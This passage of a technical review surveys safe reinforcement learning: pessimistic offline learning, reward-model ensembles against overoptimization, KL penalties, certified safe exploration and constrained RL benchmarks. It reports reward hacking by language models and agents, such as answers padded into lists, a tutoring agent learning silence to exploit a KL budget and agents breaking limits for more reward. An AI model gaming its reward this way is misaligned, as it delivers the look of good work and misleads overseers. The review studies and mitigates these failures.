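The effect disappeared when the data also included long recordings of bad behaviour. Recordings of another robot, the half-cheetah, always ran for 1,000 steps, however badly it moved. Agents trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour. On a half-cheetah dataset with scores from 0 to nearly 100, agents performed worse the further their reward was from the true one. The algorithm also mattered. With wrong rewards, conservative Q-learning did well on expert recordings of the walking robot but failed almost completely on other recordings of that robot.

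The same mechanism can preserve a harmful habit. Suppose every recorded van took School Lane, and the designers then correct the reward by deducting points for near misses. The record still has no trips on the ring road, so a strongly pessimistic agent rates that road even lower than School Lane and doesn't switch. Li and colleagues warn that offline agents may adopt racial or gender biases from their data, and that changing the reward would not easily fix them. This warning follows from their theory, but their experiments focused on records in which the bias was helpful.

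If the record contained many trips on both roads, correcting the reward could end the harm. A varied record therefore makes a pessimistic agent more vulnerable to a wrong reward but also more responsive to a correction. Whether designers should want a varied record depends on whether they trust the recorded behaviour more than the reward.

Another option is to delete the harmful part of the record. Li and colleagues removed every step with a safety violation from benchmark records and ran two ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The agents performed about as well as the best specialized safe method for each task and mostly committed few violations, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle. Deletion works only if someone has measured the harm and the remaining record still shows a safe way to do the task.

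### Taking the lowest of several scores

For language models, the reward is often an estimate. Developers ask people to choose the better of two answers, many times over, and train a *reward model* to predict their choices. They train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model may be accurate for answers like those people compared, but training pushes the language model towards answers unlike those. If training continues past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

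One pessimistic remedy is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and distrust answers on which they disagree.

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 10, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4.4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Bad answer that all models overrate | 6, 7, 6, 7, 6 | 6.4 | 6 | 6.3 |

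Averaging the scores would select the answer that only one model overrates. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance excludes that answer, but none of the three rules catches the error that the models share.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three. They used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained sets of five smaller models on its choices. The models in each set differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they reversed 25 percent of the choices, because human raters disagree about that often.

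In one test, called *best-of-n*, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked one. Measured by the gold model, ensembles improved the result by up to about 30 percent over a single reward model, or 75 percent with the reversed choices. Generating more answers never lowered quality under the lowest score or the variance penalty, but it did under the average with the reversed choices. In reinforcement learning with PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced the decline in quality, and adding a small penalty for departing from the original language model eliminated it. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times larger, and the answers were noticeably worse.

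In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human choices and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each into a reward model five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for every task and size, with similar accuracy on familiar answers. The models disagreed more as training changed the answers, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

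Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from the same run. When the largest reward models chose among summaries of Reddit posts, an evaluator preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with five models from the same pretraining run, and 90 percent with five from different runs. These ensembles averaged their models' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the lowest score instead worked worse overall, although it had a slight advantage for summaries with smaller reward models.

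They also found five ways of earning a high score that no ensemble prevented, because its members made the same mistake. About 8 percent of the assistant answers in the human data were lists. After training, the share was about half, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. An ensemble can detect uncertainty near the answers it trained on, but far from those answers its members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

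Adding more members to the ensemble does not solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proved that as an ensemble grows, its members' independent errors average out but any bias they share remains. This also helps explain the better results of Coste and colleagues. Reversing choices at random adds errors with no consistent direction, whereas people who slightly prefer long summaries bias all the reward models in the same direction.

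### Pessimism when choosing an answer

Newer methods apply pessimism when a trained model selects an answer, without further training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N, which picks the answer the reward model scores highest, can get worse as the number of answers grows. This is because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare answer that the reward model badly overrates. The loss can grow roughly as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ for $N$ answers, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's average squared error on the language model's own answers. A hundred times as many answers could therefore make the loss ten times larger.

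Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, first scores $N$ answers and finds a threshold $\lambda$ at which the weights

$$w(y) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

average 1. Here $\hat r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and a larger $\beta$ means more pessimism. The method then generates new answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose that out of 100 answers, one is a hack that scores 1, ten are good and score 0.8, and the rest are poor and score 0.2. Best-of-100 returns the hack. With $\beta$ = 0.05, the pessimistic method returns a good answer about 87 percent of the time and the hack about 13 percent. At this setting, the method can multiply the language model's probability of any answer by at most about 20. It would therefore return a hack that the model produces once in 100,000 answers no more than about once in 5,000, whereas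 best-of-n with a million answers would almost certainly return it.

The pessimistic method protects against a hack only when the hack is rare. If 30 of the 100 answers were hacks, 10 were good and 60 were poor, the method would return a hack every time. Earlier training on a flawed reward could produce a model that hacks this often.

Huang and colleagues also tested both methods on school mathematics problems. As the number of sampled answers grew, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, although the reward model's scores kept rising. The pessimistic method did not show this decline, but its guarantee requires a suitable $\beta$, which depends on quantities that developers may not know.

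*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) showed when selecting answers more strongly by a flawed score must eventually reduce their quality, and proposed a way to tune the selection so that it stops before that point. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) introduced another pessimistic rule, whose results kept improving as the number of answers grew, while those of best-of-n improved and then declined.

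### Staying close to a policy that only imitates a trusted one

Another common safeguard is to penalize a model during reward training for departing from a *base policy*, usually the model as it was before that training. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which for a policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\pi_0$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

If the base policy takes an action once in 1,000 times and the agent always takes it, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats. If the base policy never takes it, the divergence is infinite. A trusted base policy that never takes a terrible action would therefore rule that action out completely.

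A base language model, however, only predicts what people would write, and it can't rule out everything they would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* showed that an agent could therefore have zero divergence from the model, by copying its probabilities exactly, and still diverge infinitely from the people.

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that assigns some probability to every computable pattern, and more to simpler ones. One such pattern is that people behave normally until some new event occurs and then follow a simple plan for maximizing reward. Data from before the event are consistent with this pattern, so the predictor must still give it some probability. An agent that waits for the event and then switches to the plan incurs a single, limited KL penalty, however long it follows the plan. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that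 have never happened before keep occurring.

To test part of the argument, Cohen and his co-authors trained an agent on top of the language model Mixtral. The agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral itself wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward from 0 to 1 for how positive the reply sounded, with 0.5 for an empty reply. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

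With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student's replies became empty too, each earning a reward of 0.5, and the agent reduced the line spacing to fit more of them into the conversation. Most of the KL divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns. After that, silence was a likely continuation even for Mixtral, so repeating it added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent shifted only partly towards silence. GPT-3.5 chose the original Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat agent in 89 percent of comparisons and over the 10-nat agent in 85 percent.

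A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model would do only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and his co-authors doubted that real teachers fall silent this way even that often. They also found that, with the same total budget, the share of empty replies was at least as high in longer conversations. Behaviour can therefore change a lot even when the average penalty per word is small.

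The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. It confirmed that an agent can push a base model into a simple habit with little KL divergence, but it did not test the theorem's claim that plans for nearly maximal reward are simple in general.

The paper proposes replacing the ordinary predictor with the pessimistic imitator described earlier, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022). Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large language model. An ensemble might approximate it, but the paper expresses reluctance to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is good reason to think the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. The shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found show how hard it would be to establish such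 coverage.

### Pessimism in the three cases of lock-in

Pessimism usually makes lock-in worse when an alternative is untried, as in the bandit proofs, and an offline agent can't try it. The exception is when the recorded data already contains enough examples of the better action, as in the mixed recordings of the walking robot.

When two actions tie, conservative Q-learning favours the one that is more common in the record, so a harmful habit remains the preferred action. A KL penalty has a milder effect. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty is proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty, so two actions with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the base policy. In the earlier policy-gradient example, a harmful action rose from 10 to 95 percent while an equally rewarded safe one fell from 5 to 4. With a KL penalty,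 the harmful action would stay twice as common as the safe one, and the two would end at no more than about 67 and 33 percent.

Pessimism is most useful against a reward error when the hack is still rare and the reward models disagree about it. It gives little protection if they all overrate the hack. Once the hack is common in the recorded data or the base policy, pessimism can preserve it as it would any other common behaviour. Developers who add pessimism after a hack has spread would first need to remove the hacked examples or return to an earlier model.

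## Experiments with exploration that starts from a known safe region

Unlike offline learning, safe exploration lets an agent test untried actions, but only those that its measurements already show to be safe enough. The usual procedure starts from a *seed set*, a few actions or states that the designers know are safe. The agent measures how safe these are, works out how much worse their neighbours could be, and certifies those that would be acceptable even in the worst case. It explores only certified options, and each new measurement may let it certify more.

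Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced a version called SafeOpt. It relies on the assumption that similar actions are about equally safe. Let $h$ be the lowest acceptable level of safety, $\ell(x)$ a lower confidence bound on the safety of action $x$, and $L$ the most that safety can change per unit of distance. The agent certifies another action $x'$ if

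$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two actions. The confidence bounds come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits a smooth curve to noisy measurements and estimates its own uncertainty at every point.

### One expansion step

Suppose a program chooses when delivery vans leave for School Lane. Its safety measure is the average distance between a van and the nearest pedestrian, which must be at least 2 metres. The designers know that this average changes by at most 2 metres per hour of departure time, and that 11:00 is safe. After a number of trips at 11:00, the confidence interval for the average runs from 3.4 to 3.8 metres. The lower end is 1.4 metres above the limit, so any departure within 1.4 / 2 = 0.7 hours of 11:00 must also be safe. The program can now use every time from 10:18 to 11:42. If it keeps testing the earliest time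 it has certified, it might get these results:

| Departure time tested | Confidence interval (metres) | Margin above the limit | Earliest time now certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 3.4 to 3.8 | 1.4 | 10:18 |
| 10:18 | 3.0 to 3.4 | 1.0 | 9:48 |
| 9:48 | 2.6 to 3.0 | 0.6 | 9:30 |
| 9:30 | 2.2 to 2.4 | 0.2 | 9:24 |

The steps shrink because they are getting closer to the school run. Between 8:15 and 9:15 the true average is below 2 metres, and no certified step can cross that hour. The program will therefore never send a van at 7:15, even though vans leaving then might meet almost nobody and deliver 9 parcels instead of 6.

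Each round, SafeOpt considers the certified actions that might be the best and those that might enlarge the certified set, and tests whichever is most uncertain, so it does not always test the edge. Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, it never chooses an action below the limit and eventually finds an action nearly as good as the best one it can reach through certified steps. The proof concerns averages, so a single trip could still pass too close to someone. The original version uses the reward as the safety measure, while later versions measure the two separately, as in the van example.

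### Why a better action can stay out of reach

Sui and colleagues acknowledged that no safe algorithm can guarantee finding the best action overall. *BOATS* (2024) gives a numerical example in which settings from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15 are safe and the best setting is 14. SafeOpt started in the lower region and never reached 14. The main theorem of *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still guarantees only the best reachable action, and *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) warns that a poor seed set combined with cautious settings can keep the search close to where it began.

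An agent that pursues reward too eagerly can also miss a better action that it could have reached through certified steps. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule, SAFE-UCB, which always takes the certified action with the highest upper confidence bound, on 100 random functions from 100 starting points each. SAFE-UCB had higher regret on average because it sometimes got stuck at a local best, ignoring poor actions at the edge of the certified set when testing them would have made better ones reachable. In an ordinary bandit problem, optimism about reward is enough to escape lock-in, but here the agent also needs a reason to test actions that it expects to be mediocre. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes the same failure in a different selection rule, which stops expanding the certified set once the best action no longer seems likely to be near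 its edge.

An algorithm can cross a gap between safe regions by interrupting trials that go wrong. *GoSafe* (2021) tests distant settings for a robot's controller, but only from positions where a backup policy can restore safety, and it switches to that policy when necessary. This works if danger builds up slowly enough for the robot to react. An easier remedy is to include known safe actions from several regions in the seed set. In the *BOATS* example, a few starting points near 14 would have been enough. Without either remedy, crossing a gap means taking risks. In the tests in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (2022), a modified SafeOpt quickly settled on one local optimum, while a modified SAFE-UCB found better ones but ran many unsafe trials.

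### Rovers on Martian terrain

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended the procedure to agents that have to move from state to state. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the agent enter a new state only if the state passes the safety test, is one move away from a certified state, and has a safe route back.

The SafeMDP experiments used a simulated rover and a real height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, which included a hill too steep to climb and a crater with no way out. In 525 measurements, SafeMDP explored more than 80 percent of the area it could safely reach. The rover soon got stuck when it wasn't required to have a safe route back, and it drove over the edge of the crater when the safety test was removed. When it kept both rules but had no preference for states that might enlarge the set of states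 certified as safe, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

The experiment's good result supports the method in practice but does not test the theorem's guarantee, because the experiment used much narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires. The interval extends $\sqrt{\beta}$ standard deviations on either side of the estimate, and Turchetta and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2. At that setting, a normally distributed value falls below the interval about 8 percent of the time. The theorem's formula is $\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$, where $B$ and $\gamma_t$ depend on how complicated the terrain is and $\delta$ is the accepted risk. For 100 measurements and a 5 percent risk, $\beta$ would exceed 130,000 even if $\gamma_t$ were only 1, which would make the interval more than 250 times as wide as the one used. A rover with intervals that wide would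 hardly move.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, ran a similar test on a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain with randomly generated rewards. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, estimates safety by averaging nearby measurements, which takes far less computation than a Gaussian process. It first reduces uncertainty throughout the certified set without considering reward, then searches for the best policy there. They compared it with an earlier algorithm, SNO-MDP, using a version that stops expanding the certified set once its best plan leads back into it.

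CoLSAFE-MDP certified 1,979 states as safe, while SNO-MDP certified 674. CoLSAFE-MDP's final policy earned an average reward of 0.981, compared with 0.567 for SNO-MDP, and its exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73. SNO-MDP entered one unsafe state and CoLSAFE-MDP entered none, but this difference is too small to show which is safer. The rewards are consistent with the idea that an agent that stops expanding its safe region early may settle for a worse policy, although both algorithms found similar rewards on a randomly generated 20-by-20 grid.

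The count of 1,979 certified states is hard to interpret. It cannot be a number of distinct safe squares, because the Martian grid has only 1,600 squares and a sixth of them are unsafe. Murali and colleagues reused the artificial grid's limit on how fast safety changes, 0.08 per square, so the guarantee holds on Mars only if the real slopes change no faster than that.

### A safe policy to fall back on

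A complex robot has too many possible states to certify one by one. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start instead from a cautious policy that can take over at any moment. Designers can train one in a simulator or from recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, limits the total expected cost of an episode, where cost is a separate measure of harm. Before each action, it calculates

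$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t),$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the limit is 10, the cost so far is 6 and the discounted estimate is 3, the agent may go ahead. If the estimate is 5, the cautious policy takes over. Part of the estimate is a penalty for uncertainty about how the robot will move, so the agent gains freedom as it learns.

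The agent practises in its own learned simulation. A simulated episode ends whenever the cautious policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would collect from there. It therefore learns to avoid the handover when a safe alternative yields more reward. A bonus for visiting uncertain situations encourages it to expand the range of policies it can show to be safe. In a simulated task of swinging a pole upright on a cart, agents with too small a bonus failed to expand this range and performed worse.

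SOOPER stayed within its cost limits in five simulated tasks where the robot behaved differently from how it had in training. Wendl and colleagues also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five training runs, the car's average reward rose to about twice that of the cautious policy, and its cost stayed within the limit throughout. The car experiment is stronger evidence than a simulation, though the task was short and the car started afresh after every attempt.

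Wendl and colleagues proved that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the agent approaches the best policy within the cost limit. The proof relies on random variation in the cautious policy's actions, which gives every possible action some probability, but actions far from the usual one may be extremely unlikely. If actions range from −1 to 1 and the variation has a standard deviation of 0.2, one factor in the regret bound is $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. With a factor that large, the theorem sets no useful limit on how long a better alternative could remain untried.

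### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* gives each state a number that is low at the start and high in unsafe states. If the number cannot rise quickly on average, the agent is unlikely to reach an unsafe state soon. Suppose the function $B$ is at most $\eta$ at the start and at least $\nu$ in every unsafe state, and rises by at most $c$ per step on average. The chance of reaching an unsafe state within $T$ steps is then at most

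$$\frac{\eta + cT}{\nu}.$$

With $\eta$ = 0.05, $\nu$ = 1, $c$ = 0.0002 and 1,000 steps, the chance is at most 25 percent.

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy and a barrier function together on seven simulated control tasks. The final policy had no safety cost in testing on five tasks, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. It had some safety cost on the other two, and on one of these, a car climbing out of a valley, the cost was the highest of the five methods compared. According to the barrier functions, the final policy had at least a 57.2 percent chance of staying safe on the car task and at least a 97.2 percent chance on the task with the highest bound, balancing a pole on a cart.

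Training was much less safe, with violations ranging from 24 for the balanced pole to 105,113 for the ant, which trained for 600,000 steps. The ant can run faster by bending its legs, but this lowers its body below the permitted height, so the reward encourages the violation. The published algorithm also corrects an action only once the robot is in an unsafe state, so it doesn't prevent the robot from entering one. Violations became rarer during training, and 90 percent of the ant's occurred in the first 53 percent of it. Majumdar and colleagues do not report training violation counts for the four rival methods, so the experiment cannot show whether their own method explored more safely.

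The estimates for the final policies also have a weakness, because the theorem behind them requires only that each state has some action that keeps the barrier function from rising too fast. The trained policy may choose a different action.

### Constraints that block movement in one direction

A safety rule can trap an agent near danger. ATACOM, a safety method for robots, changes any action that would move the robot straight towards the edge of the permitted region. It also weakens actions that would move the robot straight away from the edge, so a robot that gets close to an obstacle has trouble leaving.

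In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the rule so that it affects only movement towards the edge. Before each action, their method calculates which constraints the action would bring the robot closer to breaking, and ignores the rest. A drone next to a wall can then fly away from it at full speed, but not towards it.

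The experiments tested the method on simulated air hockey and on a drone that follows a moving target around a pillar, with 15 runs per method. Robots learned faster than with the original rule, and violations stayed close to zero. Violations were somewhat more common in the first stage of training, when the robots moved more freely. In the hardest air hockey task, fast movements caused some small violations because the model of the robot left out its motor forces and low-level controller.

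Robots trained without constraints kept breaking the limits on the drone task and one version of air hockey, and they performed both tasks better than robots trained with constraints. This was a reward error, because the unsafe behaviour actually earned more. On another version of air hockey, unconstrained training produced a safe policy anyway.

### What the guarantees require

Four of these methods come with a proof about safety during training, but each proof depends on knowledge that designers may not have.

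| Work | What it guarantees | What the designers must know or supply |
|---|---|---|
| Turchetta and colleagues | No unsafe state during exploration, with high probability | A seed set, the result of every move, and limits on how complex the safety function is and how fast it changes |
| Murali and colleagues | The same | A seed set, the result of every move, and a limit on how fast safety changes |
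| Magliano and colleagues | No violation, if the model is exact | The robot's dynamics and a formula for every constraint |
| Wendl and colleagues | Expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability | A safe starting policy, and limits on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost change |
| Majumdar and colleagues | A maximum chance that the final policy becomes unsafe, with no limit on violations in training | A family of smooth models that includes the real dynamics |

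SOOPER's guarantee also allows some harm, because it limits the expected cost of an episode and not the cost of each step. In practice, SOOPER estimates its uncertainty from disagreement among several neural networks. Such networks can share an error, as the reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues did, which would make the agent overconfident about an unsafe action.

### Effects on the three cases of lock-in

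These methods can end a harmful habit if a safe alternative would earn more and certified steps lead to it. SafeOpt and CoLSAFE-MDP choose tests by uncertainty, so a long record of high reward does not keep them from trying something else. The ring road is harder to certify than a new departure time. Trips on School Lane, however many, cannot certify it unless the designers know how similar the two roads are. Without that knowledge, the designers would have to put the ring road in the seed set themselves. The experiments mostly used slopes, heights, positions and angles, for which similarity is easy to define.

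In a tie, the outcome depends on the limit the designers set. If the limit is 2 near misses per 100 trips, School Lane fails because it has 5, and the vans must use the ring road. If the limit is 10, both roads pass, and the vans have no reason to leave School Lane, because certification does not rank acceptable actions.

A separate safety measure helps most when the reward is wrong, as the drone experiment showed. Wendl and colleagues write that keeping reward and safety apart prevents reward hacking, but this applies only to harms that the safety measure includes. The original SafeOpt uses a single measure for both. If that measure had been the CoastRunners game score, the boat's circling would have counted as both the best action and the safest.

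Suppose the designers measure only damage to the vans. School Lane then has a perfect safety record, so the program certifies it despite the near misses. The program chooses among certified roads only by the number of parcels delivered, as it would without a safety measure. If vans deliver more parcels using School Lane, a program that began on the ring road may certify School Lane and switch to it. Designers who take the seed set from current practice may also include the harmful habit in it, and SafeOpt assumes that everything in the seed set is safe.

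An action can also stay certified as safe after it has become unsafe. In SafeOpt, SafeMDP and CoLSAFE-MDP, the certified set can only grow, because the proofs assume that the safety of an action never changes. If a school opens on a road that the program has already certified, the road stays in the set until the designers discard the old measurements and start again.

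## Experiments with constrained reinforcement learning

To certify a safe region, designers need to know how quickly safety changes from one action to the next. Constrained reinforcement learning requires only a measure of harm, called the *cost*, and a limit on it. The standard formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

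Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward in an episode (one attempt at the task), $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost, and $d$ is the limit. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed this as the standard framework for safe exploration, because engineers usually make a system safe by keeping it away from hazards.

In the reward-error version of the delivery example, vans on School Lane deliver 8 parcels per trip and have 5 near misses per 100 trips, while vans on the ring road deliver 6 parcels per trip and have no near misses. If the limit is 2 near misses per 100 trips, the best policy still sends 40 percent of vans down School Lane, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. It delivers an average of 6.8 parcels per trip. The constraint prevents 60 percent of the near misses that would occur if every van used School Lane, and only a limit of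 zero would move all the vans to the ring road.

### Raising and lowering the penalty

Designers could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. Suppose they deduct $\lambda$ parcels per trip for each near miss per 100 trips, so that School Lane is worth $8 - 5\lambda$. Every van stays on School Lane if $\lambda$ is below 0.4 and moves to the ring road if it is above 0.4. Ray and colleagues object that designers cannot check before training which penalty will give the required level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large.

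The *Lagrangian method* adjusts the penalty automatically, by repeating four steps:

1. Act with the current policy for a while.
2. Measure the average cost.
3. Raise the penalty if the cost is above the limit, and lower it (but never below zero) if the cost is under the limit.
4. Train the policy on the reward minus the penalty times the cost.

Suppose the delivery program already knows what each road delivers. It sends each batch of 100 vans down the road that is worth more, then changes $\lambda$ by 0.06 times the difference between the measured cost and the limit of 2.

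| Batch | Penalty $\lambda$ | Value of School Lane | Value of the ring road | Road taken | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.0 | 6 | School Lane | 5 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 7.1 | 6 | School Lane | 5 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 6.2 | 6 | School Lane | 5 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 5.3 | 6 | Ring road | 0 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 5.9 | 6 | Ring road | 0 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 6.5 | 6 | School Lane | 5 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 5.6 | 6 | Ring road | 0 |
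| 8 | 0.36 | 6.2 | 6 | School Lane | 5 |

Batch 8 has the same penalty as batch 3, so the pattern of batches 4 to 8 repeats from then on. Those five batches average exactly 2 near misses, but the first eight average 3.1, and every batch on School Lane exceeds the limit. A variant called PID Lagrangian reduces such swings by also responding to how fast the number of near misses is changing.

*Constrained policy optimization* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, recalculates the trade-off at every update. It picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current policy and meet the limit. If none of them meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces the constraint violation, regardless of reward.

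A penalty can break a tie or outweigh a reward error, but it produces no data about actions the agent never takes. If all the vans in a batch use School Lane and training compares each trip with the batch average, raising the penalty lowers every score and the average equally, so the policy stays the same. If one van in a thousand takes the ring road, the gap between its score and the average grows with the penalty, so training shifts towards the ring road faster. The Lagrangian method therefore amplifies the effect of any remaining exploration, but it does not help an agent that has stopped exploring entirely.

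### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Most constrained methods aim for a final policy that satisfies the constraints. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes this as the essential difference from safe exploration, which also requires every policy the agent uses during training to be safe.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, proved that an agent can meet this stricter requirement in problems with a finite number of situations and actions. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a policy that the designers know is strictly within the limit. It estimates the reward and harm of each action from past episodes, then raises both estimates to allow for uncertainty, most of all for actions it has rarely tried. Among the policies whose raised harm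 estimate is within the limit, the agent follows the one with the highest raised reward estimate. The raised reward estimates give it a reason to leave a familiar habit.

With a probability that the designers can set as high as they like, every policy the agent uses keeps expected cost within the limit, and regret grows only as the square root of the number of episodes. Earlier optimistic algorithms had similar regret, but their total constraint violation could grow at the same rate. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) proved that total violation also grows more slowly than the number of episodes when an agent estimates the limits themselves optimistically, and recommended this approach only for tasks where some risk is acceptable.

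Guaranteeing zero violation can require a very long wait. OptPess-LP keeps to its known safe policy until the inflated cost of that policy falls below a threshold. By the published formulas, the agent would repeat the safe policy for more than 30 million episodes before trying anything else, even in a small problem with ten situations, two actions and ten steps per episode. This assumes a limit of 2 on total cost, a safe policy that never incurs any cost, and an accepted risk of 5 percent. Wendl and colleagues, whose robots also combine optimism with a pessimistic fallback, write that methods with full guarantees have been hard to scale to complex problems.

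If the designers know that a strictly safe policy exists but don't know what it is, a second algorithm by Liu and colleagues keeps the total violation below a constant, however long the agent runs. But cautious episodes offset harmful ones in this total. An episode that exceeds the limit by 3 and another that stays 3 below it add up to zero, even though the second doesn't undo any harm done in the first.

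### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tasks for comparing constrained methods. A simulated robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects and wrong buttons. The robot is a simple point, a car or a four-legged "doggo". Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

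Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times on each of 18 tasks and compared the results with those of PPO, a standard method that ignored the cost. Adding a Lagrangian penalty to PPO reduced the amount by which it exceeded the cost limit to 3 percent of ordinary PPO's, but reduced its reward to 24 percent. CPO earned 78 percent of ordinary PPO's reward and exceeded the limit by 59 percent as much. They attributed CPO's violations to approximation errors.

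The doggo robot learned to walk well without constraints, but when constrained with the two Lagrangian methods, it earned only 0 to 5 percent of its unconstrained reward. The point and car robots earned 35 to 57 percent of theirs. The limit was achievable, but the doggo did not learn to walk safely and hardly did the task.

### CRAX

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a much faster benchmark, which allowed longer training and more repetitions. Its eight tasks include steering between hazards, pushing a block, running under a speed limit, walking under a low ceiling, placing feet between danger zones, and walking with some legs off the ground. Each has three difficulty levels. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven constrained methods and ordinary PPO for 500 million steps, ten times on each of the 24 combinations of task and level, again with a cost limit of 25 per episode.

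The repetitions matter because results vary widely between runs. With three runs, the number used in the Safety Gym study, the 95 percent confidence interval extended about 40 percent to either side of the average score. With five runs, it extended 22 percent.

| Method | What it does about cost | Combinations within the limit | Combinations with the best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 |
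| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a Lagrangian penalty | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the penalty with less overshoot | 79% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining cost budget | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the agent exceeds the limit | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Bounds cost while keeping each policy change small | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and reducing cost | 58% | 3 |

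No method was best on every task. PPOLag met the limit most reliably but rarely earned the most reward while doing so. The percentages count small and large violations the same. FOCOPS missed the limit on the easiest steering task with an average cost of 25.1, while ordinary PPO had a cost of 1,153 on the humanoid's running task.

On that running task, unsafe behaviour earned more reward. At the easiest level, PPO earned 5,376 points, while the best policy within the limit earned 2,443. On the block-pushing task, the rewards were nearly equal. PPO earned 64.5 points with a cost of 228, and FOCOPS earned 64.3 with a cost of 24. PPO's reward gave it no incentive to avoid the hazards, although it could have avoided most of them with almost no loss of reward. PPOCost, which subtracts the cost from the reward, did worse than FOCOPS on both measures, with 26.9 points and a cost of 151.

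### Violations that the final scores conceal

An algorithm can finish within the limit after exceeding it for much of its training. To measure this, Tomilin and colleagues used the average overshoot as a share of the limit,

$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt,$$

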